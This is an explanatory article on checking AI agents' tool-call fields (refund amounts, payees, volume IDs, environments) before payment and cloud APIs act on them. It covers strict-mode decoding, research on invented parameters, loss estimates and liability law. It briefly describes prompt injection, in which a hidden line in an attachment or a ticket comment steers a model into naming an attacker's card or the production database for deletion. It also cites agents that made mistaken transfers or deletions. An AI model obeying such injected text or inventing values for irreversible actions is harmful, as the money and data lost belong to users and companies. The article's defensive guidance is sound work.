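# Checking AI-generated request fields before an external API acts on them: payment amounts, identifiers, regions and deployment targets

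## What happens between a model's output and an external API?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. Many of these actions happen in other companies' systems, such as when a payment processor issues a refund or a cloud host deletes a disk. These companies accept instructions through an API (application programming interface), a published set of requests that a program can send over a network. The *provider* is the company whose API carries out a request, not the company that made the model.

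A request consists mostly of named values, called *request fields*, such as the order, amount and currency. In older software, a programmer's code or a person completing a form filled them in. In an agent, the model fills in at least some of them using the conversation and any other material in its context, and the provider usually does what the fields specify. A *validator* is code that inspects a proposed request before it takes effect and allows it, refuses it or refers it to a person.

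### One tool call, step by step

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, documentation for developers who build on its Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model produces text, which can include a *tool call*, a passage with a fixed structure that names a function and supplies values for its fields. Another program has to read the tool call and act on it, so it is possible to check the values before the action happens.

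The exchange begins when the software sends the model the user's message along with a list of functions it may request. OpenAI's *Function calling*, the equivalent guide for that company's models, includes refunds for lost orders among its examples of what a developer might put on the list. Each entry has a name, a description and a *schema*, which is a machine-readable description of the function's fields, their types and their permitted values. For a shop whose support agent can issue refunds, the schema might look like this:

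```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "order_id": { "type": "string" },
    "amount": { "type": "integer", "description": "In cents" },
    "currency": { "type": "string", "enum": ["EUR", "USD"] },
    "destination": { "type": "string" }
  },
  "required": ["order_id", "amount", "currency", "destination"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

Under this definition, the amount must be a whole number, the currency must be one of two codes, and the model may not add other fields. OpenAI inserts definitions like this into the text the model reads, so a description such as "In cents" also works as an instruction to the model.

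Developers can write the list by hand or fetch it from a tool server, a program that offers functions to any compatible agent. The common standard for fetching it is the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads a month of the protocol's software kits. Under the current rules, set out in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), an agent's software sends a `tools/list` message to learn which functions the server offers and a `tools/call` message to use one.

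Now suppose a customer writes that the kettle in order 1047 arrived broken and asks for the money back. The model answers with a tool call:

```json
{
  "name": "refund_order",
  "arguments": {
    "order_id": "ord_1047",
    "amount": 3850,
    "currency": "EUR",
    "destination": "card_5521"
  }
}
```

At this point no money has moved. The software parses the JSON, finds the function with that name and builds the real request from the four values. It then adds a credential, which is a secret key or token that identifies the account to the provider. In sample code from Stripe, a payment processor, the merchant's server program holds the secret key, so the model doesn't need access to it. The provider checks the credential, refunds €38.50 to the card and returns a result, perhaps a refund number. The software adds the result to the conversation and runs the model again. The model then either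 writes a reply to the customer or produces another tool call, and the loop ends when it stops requesting tools. A single response can contain several calls, and OpenAI advises developers to assume that it does, so one turn of the conversation could produce several refunds.

One exception is a small group of functions, such as web search, that Anthropic runs on its own servers. The developer's software normally receives these calls only after they have finished. Refunds and deletions in a company's own accounts typically go through functions that the developer defines and executes.

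If a value fails validation, the Model Context Protocol has the server return an ordinary tool result with an error flag and a readable message, for example that a departure date must be in the future. The agent's software should then show the message to the model so that it can correct the value and try again. An earlier proposal on the protocol's site recommended handling all failed argument checks this way so that models would need fewer attempts. This is sensible for a date in the wrong format but riskier for a wrong order number, because the model may respond to "no such order" by trying a neighbouring number, which might happen to match a real order.

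A second request raises the stakes. An engineer asks an agent to clear away a storage volume (a virtual disk rented from a cloud host) left over from a test, and the model writes:

```json
{
  "name": "delete_volume",
  "arguments": {
    "volume_id": "vol_83c1",
    "environment": "staging",
    "region": "eu-west-1"
  }
}
```

The environment is the copy of the company's system that the request should act on, such as staging for testing or production for real customers. The region is the group of data centres where the volume is stored. Fields like these can also affect where a request is sent. In one example from Model Context Protocol, a model writes `us-west1` as the region for a database query, and the agent's software copies that value into the header of the web request, where network equipment can use it to route the query.

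### The model as an untrusted client

Both requests look normal to the provider. The credential is valid because the company's own software attached it, but it only identifies the account and doesn't show where the values came from. The provider receives the same 3850 whether the model read it from the order record or made it up.

The metadata sent with a request doesn't help much either. AWS's *Policy Overview*, documentation for a product that checks agents' tool calls, shows a refund call for order 12345 with an amount of 450 and a token that records the caller's username, role and permissions. The example doesn't include the customer's complaint. The metadata that Model Context Protocol requires on every request identifies the protocol version, the calling software and the features that software supports. In *Why MCP security is different*, the security writer Schneider writes more generally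 that the protocol does not inherently carry the user's context from the agent's application to the server.

Web developers have long faced a version of this problem. A shop's web page runs in the customer's browser, so the customer can make a page that displays €40 submit €4. The standard response is to treat the browser as an untrusted client. The server treats the browser's messages as proposals and determines any important values itself. Stripe tells merchants to keep prices and availability on their own server "to prevent customer manipulation from the client", and its sample checkout identifies the product by a price ID instead of accepting a price from the browser. The sample code in Stripe's *Build an advanced integration with the Payment Intents API* computes the order total on the server.

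The rule carries over to agents fairly directly. The software should treat a model's `amount` as a proposal and, where the shop's own records determine the right figure, use that figure instead. OpenAI recommends going further and removing fields whose values the software already knows. If the customer picked the order from a menu, for example, the developer should define a `submit_refund()` function with no parameters and let the code supply the `order_id`, so that the model can't get it wrong.

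Protocol design can instead increase the number of identifiers a model has to handle. The announcement of the July release, Model Context Protocol (2026), recommends that a server that must keep state between calls, such as a shopping basket, issue an explicit identifier and have the model pass it back as an argument. The developers found that this worked better than hiding the state in the connection, because the model can see the identifier and pass it between tools. This may well be the right design for shopping baskets, but it gives the model one more identifier to copy correctly on every call.

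The comparison with browsers has limits. A dishonest customer wants to pay less, so a merchant knows roughly what to look for, but a model can make mistakes in any field and in either direction. More importantly, a server can recompute a price from its catalogue, but only the conversation shows whether the customer wanted a refund for the kettle or for everything in the parcel. It is therefore right to start by distrusting the model's values, but the server can't always recompute them.

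This distrust makes sense even if the model isn't malicious. AWS warns that an agent may misread a business rule or act outside the authority its owners meant it to have. An attacker can also change what the model requests through prompt injection, which is text in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page, that acts as an instruction. For example, a line hidden in a customer's attachment could lead the model to write a different card into `destination`, and the request would still reach the payment processor under the shop's valid credential.

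### Four tests of a value

"Is this request valid?" combines several questions that need different evidence, so it is more useful to ask four questions about each value. In the kettle example, assume the whole order cost €112.00 and the customer paid with the card `card_5521`.

| Test | Question | Refund value that fails | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Is it well formed? | `amount: "38.50"` | The schema calls for a whole number of cents, and this is text |
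| Existence | Does it refer to something real? | `order_id: "ord_1074"` | Two digits have changed places, and the shop has no such order |
| Authority | May this agent use it? | `destination: "card_9903"` | The card is real but belongs to another customer |
| Intent | Is it what the user asked for? | `amount: 11200` | This refunds the whole order, and the customer asked about the kettle |

The form test needs only the schema, and model makers can now enforce much of it while the model is generating its output. The existence test needs a lookup in the shop's records. The authority test needs a rule about who may do what. In the AWS example, a user named "refund-agent" can process refunds only when the amount is below $500. The intent test needs the customer's words or a reliable record of them.

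A value can pass any three of these tests and fail the fourth. For example, 11200 is a whole number, matches a real order total and, at €112.00, is well under a limit of that size, but it is still wrong. Which test catches a mistake can also depend on chance. If the swapped digits in `ord_1074` had matched another customer's real order, the ID would have passed the existence test, and the authority test would have had to catch the mistake.

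### Who has to validate what

Model Context Protocol requires servers to validate all tool inputs, implement access controls, limit the rate of calls and sanitise what they return (MUST). It recommends, with exceptions allowed, that the agent's software ask the user to confirm sensitive operations and show the user a call's inputs before sending it (SHOULD). Showing the inputs is meant to prevent data leaks, but it would also let a customer notice a refund of the wrong size.

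The examples of input errors given with the instruction "Validate all tool inputs" concern only form: a date in the wrong format and a value out of range. The standard's non-binding design advice on identifiers also covers whether an identifier exists and who may use it. A server should return an error for an unknown or expired identifier. If it authenticates its callers, it should also check on every call that the caller may use the identifier, because "a handle is a name, not a capability". Knowing the number of a basket or a storage volume should not be enough to act on it.

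The model makers leave the remaining work to the developer, whose code runs the function. OpenAI suggests listing permitted values and structuring fields so that contradictory requests can't be expressed, which again helps with form. Developers can also let a library run the whole loop automatically. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes one such library, the Tool Runner, and points developers to the manual method when they need custom control over execution. Automation removes a natural place to pause, so the developer has to add one back. *Tool Use Concepts*, a guide for developers who use such a runner, recommends validating inputs inside any function that sends email, changes a database or moves money, and suggests that developers consider asking for confirmation before destructive operations.

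These rules are weakest at checking whether a request matches what was intended. Only the confirmation prompt and the display of inputs address this directly. Both are recommendations, and both depend on a person reading four fields closely enough to notice that 11200 should have been 3850. Stricter validation on the tool server can't make up for this, because the server never received the customer's message about the kettle.

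## Why can a well-formed request carry a wrong value?

Form is the easiest of the four tests to automate. Several companies now offer a strict mode, which makes a model's tool calls follow the developer's schema. Strict mode prevents the kettle refund from going out with `amount: "38.50"`, but the refund can still go out with an amount of 11200 or to another customer's card, and a deletion can still target a production volume. Strict modes are worth using, but they only constrain the text of a request and have no access to the facts that determine whether a value is right.

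### How a strict mode restricts the output

A language model produces text one token (a word fragment or a few digits) at a time. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The program that runs the model picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Under *constrained decoding*, the program first works out which tokens could still lead to text that fits the schema. It sets the probability of every other token to zero, scales up the rest so that they add to one, and picks from those. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* calls this "grammar-constrained sampling". Ted Sanders of OpenAI, quoted in Willison's *OpenAI structured outputs*, says that OpenAI's version converts the schema into a context-free grammar, a set of rules for what may follow what.

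The refund schema allows two currencies, EUR and USD. Suppose the customer paid in pounds, and at the currency field the model assigns 90% probability to GBP, 7% to EUR and 3% to USD. The program removes GBP and rescales EUR to 70% and USD to 30%. The finished request is valid, but its currency is wrong whichever one is chosen. The model should have told the customer that this tool can't refund pounds, but once it has started writing the field, the grammar allows only EUR or USD.

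Numeric limits can have the same side effect. If the schema caps a refund at 50000 cents and the customer is owed €600, the model can't write 60000, so it may write a smaller number that nobody asked for. A validator that ran afterwards would have rejected 60000, and someone could have investigated.

Strict modes are still a large improvement on what came before. OpenAI's earlier JSON mode produced valid JSON but did not guarantee that it would match a particular schema, as the company acknowledged in *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024). The newer guarantee does not cover responses where the model refuses the request or reaches its length limit before finishing. Sanders also warned that failures become "rarer but more catastrophic", because a model that goes wrong can get stuck in a loop of technically valid output.

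### Which checks each company enforces

An ordinary schema validator runs after the model has finished. It checks that every required field is present and has the right type, that numbers are within any minimum or maximum limits, and that values come from any permitted list. It can also check that text matches a pattern, such as `ord_` followed by four digits. Strict modes move some of these checks into the generation step, but the companies differ on which ones. The numeric limits matter most for payments.

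OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* lists minimum, maximum and pattern among the rules OpenAI enforces, except on fine-tuned models, which have had extra training on a customer's own examples. If a schema contains a rule that strict mode doesn't support, the API returns an error, so the developer finds out immediately.

Anthropic's strict mode does not enforce numeric limits. Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models* excludes them for Claude, and AWS's *Structured output* lists minimum and maximum as unsupported in Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, most of Anthropic's helper libraries remove these limits before sending the schema. The helper that the page recommends also validates the response. A developer who writes `"maximum": 50000` and uses Claude therefore relies on a check after generation, and should make sure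 that one runs.

The entries below for Google's Gemini models come from dottxt's *Provider Comparison*, as does the information on how Anthropic handles patterns and permitted values. dottxt last verified the comparison in February 2026 and sells a competing product, so its table deserves some caution.

| Check | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | Yes, and every field must be required | Yes, and fields may be optional | Yes, and fields may be optional |
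| Types | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Permitted values | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Minimum and maximum | Yes, except on fine-tuned models | No | Yes |
| Patterns | Yes, except on fine-tuned models | Yes | No |
| Response to an unsupported rule | API returns an error | Helper library removes the rule and checks the response afterwards | API ignores the rule without warning |

Gemini's reported behaviour is the most awkward for a developer, because the schema could contain a pattern for order numbers for months with no effect.

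Even a perfect strict mode can enforce only what a schema can express. A refund should not exceed the total of its order, but a schema can set only one fixed maximum for all orders. An earlier version of Anthropic's page on strict tool use told developers there was "No need to validate and retry tool calls", which is fair for types but not for values. In the page's example, a booking for two passengers, strict mode ensures that the passenger count is a number such as 2 rather than the word "two". It would also accept 3, and the airline would sell an extra seat.

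### What remains once the form is right

Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, sorted the ways in which models fill in parameters wrongly. (A parameter is a request field of a tool.) Three annotators read runs of ToolLLaMA, a model trained to use tools, and revised their categories until they agreed almost perfectly. They ended up with five:

- *Missing information*: the model leaves out a value that the task needs.
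- *Hallucination name*: the model adds a field that the tool doesn't have.
- *Specification mismatch*: the value has the wrong type, range or format.
- *Redundant information*: the model fills in a field that the user never mentioned, such as a cap on the number of results.
- *Task deviation*: the value is acceptable to the tool but doesn't fit the task, such as the wrong region, time or ID.

A good strict mode prevents invented field names and most specification mismatches. It can also ensure that required fields are present, although the model may invent values to fill them. It does not catch redundant information or task deviation. This matters because task deviation was the most frequent failure in most of the researchers' tests, while invented field names never exceeded 4%.

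"Task deviation" describes the result, but the cause matters more when designing a check, because a lookup that catches an invented order number won't catch a real one from the wrong record. There are at least five causes.

### The model invents the value

An engineer writes "delete the leftover test volume" without naming a region. The `delete_volume` function requires one, so the model supplies `eu-west-1`, a common region that looks right.

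The design of the schema can encourage wrong values. OpenAI's strict mode requires every field to be marked as required, and the model returns a value for each. A developer has to remember to allow `null`, meaning "nothing given", for any field that might have no value. The refund schema in the kettle example doesn't allow `null` for `destination`, so a model that begins the call has to name some card. OpenAI warns that a model will try to fit the schema even when the input is unrelated to it, and that this can produce hallucinated values.

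Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026), in *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, measured how often two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-xLAM-2-8B, invented values when a request was incomplete. A much larger model played a user who revealed a goal bit by bit. This simulated user kept a hidden checklist with a 1 for each parameter it had already conveyed and a 0 for the rest. If the goal was a flight from Melbourne to Sydney on 26 March 2027 and the user had only said "I want to fly to Sydney", the destination had a 1, and the origin and date had 0s. An agent that then booked the flight with a date it chose itself had produced an *ungrounded* parameter. A human annotator verified the labels in the test sets.

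Qwen3-4B produced ungrounded parameters in 35.0% of the 303 cases in the researchers' own test set, and in 20.7% of 522 cases from ToolAlpaca, a collection of scenarios with real-world APIs. The models omitted parameters in fewer than 0.2% of runs, so a check for required fields would have caught almost nothing.

The rates do not carry over to ordinary use, because Vijayvargiya and Lokesh chose scenarios that would reliably trigger the problem and made their simulated user vague on purpose. A shop whose customers mostly quote an order number should see far fewer invented values. But the rate of invented identifiers in one factory system was 43%, so the problem isn't confined to artificial tests.

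Xiong and colleagues tested this more directly on GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, ToolLLaMA-v2 and Qwen2.5-Plus. In 600 runs per model, they deleted one piece of parameter information from the user's request and compared the model's new values with the original ones. Task deviation appeared in 42% to 59% of cases, depending on the model and on whether they removed the first or the last parameter. Only about 4% to 11% of the wrong values were close to the original in wording.

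Some of that deviation is probably just variation between runs. Two of the models also deviated in about 19% or 20% of cases when the researchers only changed the naming style of the keys in a tool's output (`orderId` for `order_id`, say). If the renaming test serves as a baseline, the missing information accounts for roughly 30 to 55 percentage points, which is still a large effect. The conversations also had only a single turn, so the agent could not ask the user and receive an answer.

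Vijayvargiya and Lokesh found that models often aren't visibly unsure when they invent a value. Qwen3-4B regularly gave more than 80% probability to tokens it had made up. They also tested whether token uncertainty could separate invented values from grounded ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, token uncertainty scored 0.67 on their own test set and 0.49 on the unfamiliar APIs.

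### The model copies from the wrong record

Suppose the customer has two recent orders, the €112.00 order with the kettle and `ord_1052`, a €64.00 coffee grinder. The agent looks up both, and the model writes `ord_1052` even though the customer's message was about the kettle. OpenAI's strict mode produces fields in the order the schema lists them, so the model already has `ord_1052` in its context when it predicts the amount, and it may well write 6400. The order exists, it belongs to this customer and the amount matches its total. A validator that compares the fields with each other or with the shop's records therefore finds no error, because the mistake shows only when the request is compared with the customer's message.

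The same can happen with the volume, if the agent lists twenty of them and the model takes the ID from the line above.

Vijayvargiya and Lokesh found that 51.1% of the ungrounded values on their own test set, and 56.7% on the unfamiliar APIs, also appeared elsewhere in the context. They attribute this to models combining unrelated fragments. Some matches must be coincidences, since a value like 2 or "true" will turn up in most conversations, so these figures are better read as upper limits on the share of ungrounded values that models copied.

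They do show that searching the conversation for a value is a poor test. About half of the ungrounded values would pass, while 27% of the grounded values in the first test set and 19% in the second would fail because the user had expressed them in other words. On the scale above, a simple text match scored 0.67 and 0.73. Provenance tracking is meant to improve on this by recording where each value came from.

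The study's own training data shows how easy this mistake is to overlook. The automatic labelling cleared any flagged value whose exact text appeared anywhere in the user's messages, so it would also have cleared a value taken from the wrong part of the conversation. The human annotator corrected the test sets but not the training set.

### The value was right earlier

A value can be correct when the agent reads it and wrong by the time the agent sends the request. Suppose an agent reads an order record showing that €38.50 is still refundable for a kettle. A colleague then refunds €20.00 by hand, leaving €18.50. When the customer confirms the refund a few minutes later, the model writes 3850 because the old figure is still in its context. Similarly, a volume may have been left over from a test this morning, but somebody has since restored a production backup onto it.

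A value can be fully grounded, meaning it is traceable to a specific tool result, and still be out of date. The model works from the text of that result, which doesn't change when the database does. The problem is worse in long conversations, or when a summary keeps the number but drops the time it was retrieved. Lobstar Wilde, an AI agent, made a mistaken transfer for this kind of reason.

The remedy is for code to read the record again just before acting, rather than use the value in the model's context. None of the three studies in this section separately measures how often outdated values occur.

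### The model converts badly

Suppose a customer requests a refund of "€38.50" and the schema requires the amount in cents. The model has to multiply by 100. If it skips this step and writes 38, the value is a whole number within any sensible limit, and the API refunds the customer 38 cents. Constrained decoding can contribute to this mistake. If the model starts to write 38.50, the program blocks the decimal point because the schema requires an integer, and the model may end the number there. Without constrained decoding, the request would have contained 38.50, and a validator would have rejected it.

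Region fields can have a similar problem. Xiong and colleagues give the example of a tool that expects a two-letter code for `region`. When a user asked about Australia, the model wrote "Australia" in one run, and the call failed. In another run it wrote "US", which has the right format but is the wrong country. The failed call is the better outcome because somebody will notice it.

Sometimes a format requires more information than the user gave. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh describe a user who says "2 PM" to a tool that needs a full date and time. The agent keeps the time and makes up the date. Their detector sometimes missed fields like this, where only part of the value was invented.

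The developer may also be at fault. When Xiong and colleagues put wrong data types in the tools' documentation, specification mismatches rose to 20–24% on all four models. Task deviation reached 46% on GPT-3.5-Turbo and 49% on GPT-4o-mini, but only 14% on Qwen2.5-Plus. Omitting "in cents" from the description of `amount` could plausibly cause similar errors, although they didn't test that.

### The value comes from injected text

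The last cause is prompt injection. The engineer asks the agent to clean up after a test, and the agent reads the test's ticket. Somebody has commented on it that the leftover volume is `vol_10aa`, which is the customer database. The model copies the ID accurately. The ID is well formed, the volume exists, and the company's credential allows the deletion.

This differs from copying from the wrong record mainly because somebody chose the value. An accidental mix-up usually produces a random order or volume, often a harmless one. An attacker picks the most damaging value that will pass, and can adjust it to stay under a limit. We can therefore learn very little about this case from rates measured without an attacker. Xiong and colleagues added distracting information to the user's request, in the style of the real parameters. They found at most about five percentage points more task deviation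 than in their renaming test, but the added information was noise and wasn't written to be obeyed.

### Wrong values and wrong tools

An agent can also choose the wrong function, for example by cancelling an order it should refund. Checking the fields does not catch this, so it is useful to know how the two kinds of mistake compare.

On their own test set, Vijayvargiya and Lokesh found ungrounded parameters in 35.0% of cases and the wrong tool in 23.4%. On the unfamiliar APIs, the rates were 20.7% and 3.1%, respectively. These figures come from a single 4-billion-parameter model and exclude syntax errors. In long conversations on the unfamiliar APIs, only 27% of failed runs contained either kind of mistake. The rest failed for more basic reasons, such as malformed calls or calls to tools that didn't exist.

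*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) tested larger models on business software. The researchers built working replicas of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar and gave nine models 224 tasks, such as finding and deleting a misfiled document. In 147 of the tasks, the request left out identifiers that the agent had to find by querying the service. The researchers compared the state of the service before and after each run, and a run scored zero if it changed anything it shouldn't have.

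Gemini 3 Flash then labeled the errors in a sample of the runs, of which 3,955 were usable. Of these, 43.3% had parameter errors and 10.3% used the wrong endpoint (the API's equivalent of the wrong tool). DeepSeek-v3.2 had the lowest rate of parameter errors, at 24.1% of its runs, and Llama-4-Scout had the highest, at 80.9%.

All three comparisons suggest that models pick the right operation more reliably than they fill in its fields. The size of the difference is harder to determine. Agent-Diff's parameter category combines invented values with missing fields, wrong types and malformed values, many of which a strict mode or the API itself would stop. The agents wrote their own code to call the services, so no strict mode checked their requests, and in half of the runs they had no API documentation. One of the nine models under test also assigned the labels, and a run counts even if the agent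 later noticed the error and fixed it.

An agent's ability to recover from errors is less reassuring than it sounds, because it depends on the API returning an error. The agent can act on the error message it gets for a malformed date, but when a value is well-formed and wrong, the API reports success and the agent has no reason to check again.

Agent-Diff also can't show much about outdated state or injection. Each run starts from a fresh copy that only the agent can change. This helps make comparisons fair, but it excludes changes made by other people, such as a colleague issuing a refund by hand.

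None of the three studies includes a flagship model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Xiong and colleagues used models from 2024 and earlier, and the nine in Agent-Diff include smaller models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Stronger models probably invent fewer values and ask the user more often, but these studies didn't test that. A company that deploys one should measure how often it invents values on the company's own requests.

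### Is a correct guess a fault?

Suppose the customer has two cards on file, and the model picks `card_5521` without reading the order record. That happens to be the card the customer paid with, so the money goes to the right place and nobody complains.

Vijayvargiya and Lokesh would still count this as a hallucination, because their definition includes any value the user never supplied, explicitly or implicitly, even if it is plausible or factually correct. For a refund, values from the shop's own record of the order should also be acceptable, since that record is as good a source as the customer. The model in this example used neither source.

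This seems right to me for payments and deletions, if "fault" refers to the process and not to the outcome.

A model that guessed the right card for one refund will guess for the next customer too. A team that judges its agent only by results will record the lucky guess as a success and discover the guessing only when a refund reaches the wrong card. If the customer had a choice of cards, the model also made that choice without their consent.

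The counter-argument is that an agent must infer some values to be useful, because people leave out details they expect the listener to fill in. A support agent that asks for the currency, card and reason code before every refund is no more useful than a slow web form. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh partly agree. They count a value as grounded if the user implied it, so an agent may turn "tomorrow" into a date or "New York" into an airport code.

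It can be hard to tell which values a request implies. In one of their examples, a user says "Send an email about X", and the agent writes a subject and a body. Their detector flags both as ungrounded, although they concede that human judges might accept them. In another, a user asks a phone assistant to turn on power saving, and the tool requires a choice between medium, maximum and adaptive. Most people would probably rather get any of the three than be asked which one they want. The caps on search results that Xiong and colleagues classify as redundant information are similar. They usually don't make the call fail, but they can hide results the user wanted.

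Considering the consequences of a wrong guess resolves much of the disagreement. A poor choice of power-saving mode takes seconds to reverse, and a user can read a draft email before it goes out, but a deleted volume may be unrecoverable.

Who chose the default also matters. For example, a shop can decide that refunds always go back to the original card and have its own code fill in `destination`. The customer answers no extra questions, and the value comes from a written policy that the shop can defend.

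An agent that lacks a value can sometimes look it up instead of guessing or asking the user. Xiong and colleagues saw models call another tool to find the missing information when one was available. In Agent-Diff, runs in which the agent looked up the correct value tended to score higher, significantly so for eight of the nine models, though Pysklo and colleagues caution that this association doesn't prove cause. For the deletion, the agent can read the region from the volume's record, but it shouldn't use a lookup to infer which volume the engineer meant. If the lookup returns three leftover test volumes, the agent has to ask which one to delete.

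## Which fields do the most harm when they are wrong?

A company that deploys an agent has to decide which fields to look up, limit or ask a person about. Error rates alone are a poor guide because some errors do far more harm than others. A model could put the wrong reason code on refunds every day without much harm, while a single deletion in the wrong environment could put a small company out of business.

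### What makes a wrong value costly

The harm from a wrong field depends first on whether anyone can undo the effect. A shop that refunds 38 cents instead of €38.50 can send the rest the next day. If it refunds €112.00, it needs the customer to return the excess. No bank can recall a cryptocurrency transfer like Lobstar Wilde's. Deleting a volume, as an agent did at the software company PocketOS, is final unless a copy exists elsewhere.

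In some fields, a larger wrong value does more harm. If a model writes cents where the API expects euros, the payment is 100 times too large. If it orders 500 servers instead of 5, the customer is billed for 495 extra servers every hour. Setting a maximum limits these losses, but it can't help with a field like `environment`, which holds a name such as `production` instead of a number.

Some errors stay hidden longer than others. Customers will probably report an underpayment but may not report an overpayment. If the callback address (the web address where a provider sends notices of later events) is wrong, the provider could send customer data to a stranger for months. Finding an error early helps most when there is still something to undo or stop.

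Errors are also harder to catch when many valid values lie close to the right one. If a shop numbers its orders in sequence, almost every number near 1047 is a real order, so checking that the order exists catches few slips. A slip in a long random identifier almost never produces another real identifier. The Model Context Protocol recommends such opaque identifiers partly because identifiers with a visible structure encourage guessing. Opaque identifiers don't help when the model copies a real identifier from the wrong record. If a field permits only `staging` and `production`, choosing the wrong one still gives a valid value.

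The company that runs the validator may not bear the loss when a field is wrong. If it counts only its own losses, it will under-protect fields whose errors harm customers.

### Expected loss

These considerations fit into one estimate for each field:

expected loss per request = chance that the value is wrong × chance that nothing stops it × cost if it takes effect

Close neighbours raise the second factor and often the first. The damage depends on how easily the error can be reversed, how large it is and how long it stays hidden. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

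| Field | Chance of a wrong value | Chance that nothing stops it | Cost | Expected loss per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `reason` on a refund | 5% | 90% | €0.50 | €0.0225 |
| `environment` on a deletion | 0.02% | 50% | €100,000 | €10.00 |

The reason code is wrong 250 times as often as the environment field, but the environment field's expected loss is about 440 times as high. Rough estimates are enough to rank the two fields, because their expected losses would be equal only if the cost of a wrong deletion fell to €225.

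The same figures help decide which checks are worth paying for. Suppose confirming a deletion costs €1 of an engineer's time and catches half of the wrong environments that would otherwise get through. The check saves €5 per deletion, while a €1 check on the reason code could save at most 2.25 cents.

The chance of a rare error is hard to measure. A team that has seen no wrong environment in 300 deletions can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 1%. At 1%, the expected loss in the second row would be €500 per request. For fields whose errors can't be undone, using the top of the plausible range is safer than treating a clean record as proof that errors won't happen.

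An average can also hide a ruinous loss. In the example, one deletion in 10,000 costs €100,000 and the rest cost nothing. A company that couldn't survive that loss should block the error even if the average looks affordable. If prompt injection can influence a field, the estimate should use the cost of the worst value the validator would accept.

### Ten fields compared

The table lists the fields roughly in order of how much protection they need, starting with the most. The order is a judgement about a typical company, not a measurement.

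| Field | Typical error | Can anyone reverse it? | Strongest check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource identifier | A real volume or database from the wrong line of a list | Not after deletion, unless a separate backup exists | Read the resource's current record and refuse if its owner, purpose or use doesn't fit the task |
| Environment | Production instead of staging | Often for a deployment, rarely for a deletion | Give the agent a credential that works in only one environment |
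| Payee | Someone else's real account, or an attacker's | Often only if the recipient cooperates | Have code fill it in from the original payment or an approved list |
| Permission or visibility setting | Public instead of private | The setting, yes; copies that others have made, no | Forbid public access by a rule the agent can't change |
| Callback address | A test address or an outsider's server | The address, yes; data already sent, no | Accept only exact addresses on an approved list |
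| Amount | The whole order instead of one item, or the wrong unit | An underpayment easily, an overpayment only with help | Recompute it from current records, and cap it at the balance still refundable |
| Currency | A common default instead of the order's currency | As for amount | Copy it from the original payment |
| Customer or order identifier | Another recent order, or a neighbouring number | Depends on the action; nobody can take back disclosed personal data | Take the customer from the login and confirm that the order is theirs |
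| Quantity | An extra digit | Usually until goods ship or usage charges build up | Set a maximum and ask a person about unusual values |
| Region | A familiar default | Usually, by moving or recreating the resource | Read it from the resource's record, or use a fixed list for new resources |

A company should do this ranking separately for each operation, because the harm a wrong field can do depends on the operation. A read-only query with the wrong region probably returns an empty result, but a deletion may delete the wrong disk, and a backup may copy personal data to a country where the company has promised not to store it. The amount would rank higher for a company that pays suppliers, because it may come from an outside document and has no natural limit, such as the order total for a refund.

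### Why fields need judging together

The value of a payment amount depends on its currency. In an API that counts in each currency's smallest unit, 3850 means €38.50 with `EUR` and ¥3,850 with `JPY`, because the yen has no cents. A limit of 50000 on the amount alone therefore allows payments of up to €500 or ¥50,000.

Resource names have the same problem. A volume called `test-data` may exist in staging and in production, under several accounts and in several regions. Suppose the agent may work in three accounts, two environments and four regions. A validator that checks each field against its own list of allowed values accepts all 24 combinations, although the leftover volume is in only one of them. The other 23 either fail or point to something else with the same name. The validator should look up the resource that the full combination identifies and check that it matches the task.

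### Who pays for an agent's mistake?

AI systems have no legal personhood in the US, so the loss from an agent's mistake must fall on a user, a developer, a platform or some other legal party, according to a law firm's analysis relayed in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026). Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026) found no law specific to agents' purchases in force in the US, EU or UK in November 2026. Its summaries of the rules are second-hand, and Chargeflow has an interest in the subject because it sells merchants protection against chargebacks (card payments that a cardholder's bank reverses).

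Regulation E is the main rule for debit cards and electronic transfers from US consumers' accounts. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, describes the law on disputes between a user and a bank as largely settled. A consumer who gives an agent payment credentials has authorised whatever it does with them, even outside the consumer's instructions, until the consumer tells the bank that the agent no longer has permission.

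Others are less sure. The official reading of the regulation deals with people, such as a relative who borrows a card, and Chargeflow found no guidance from the US consumer finance regulator on whether software counts. The US Consumer Bankers Association (CBA) calls the application of existing consumer protection rules to agents' payments uncertain. Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, warns that AI tools could dramatically increase banks' liability. If an agent wrongly transfers $2,000 and the consumer reports it the next day, the consumer bears the full $2,000 on Goodwin's reading, but only $50 if the transfer counts as unauthorised, according to Chargeflow's summary.

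Regulation Z, which covers US credit cards, treats a payment as authorised if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Goodwin thinks this arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions. Cardholders can still dispute goods that they didn't accept or that the merchant didn't deliver as agreed, and in practice the merchant then bears the loss.

Visa's rules hold the cardholder responsible "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction", as quoted by the software company TinyFish. According to Chargeflow, the 24 October 2026 edition keeps this principle and the existing dispute rules, but adds no dispute procedure for agents.

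US wires and business payment orders follow Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which is state law. As Goodwin explains, a bank and its customer can agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure. If the bank follows that procedure in good faith, a payment order generally binds the customer even if nobody authorised it. This rule is hard on a company whose agent pays suppliers, because a request with valid credentials may well satisfy the procedure while naming the wrong account.

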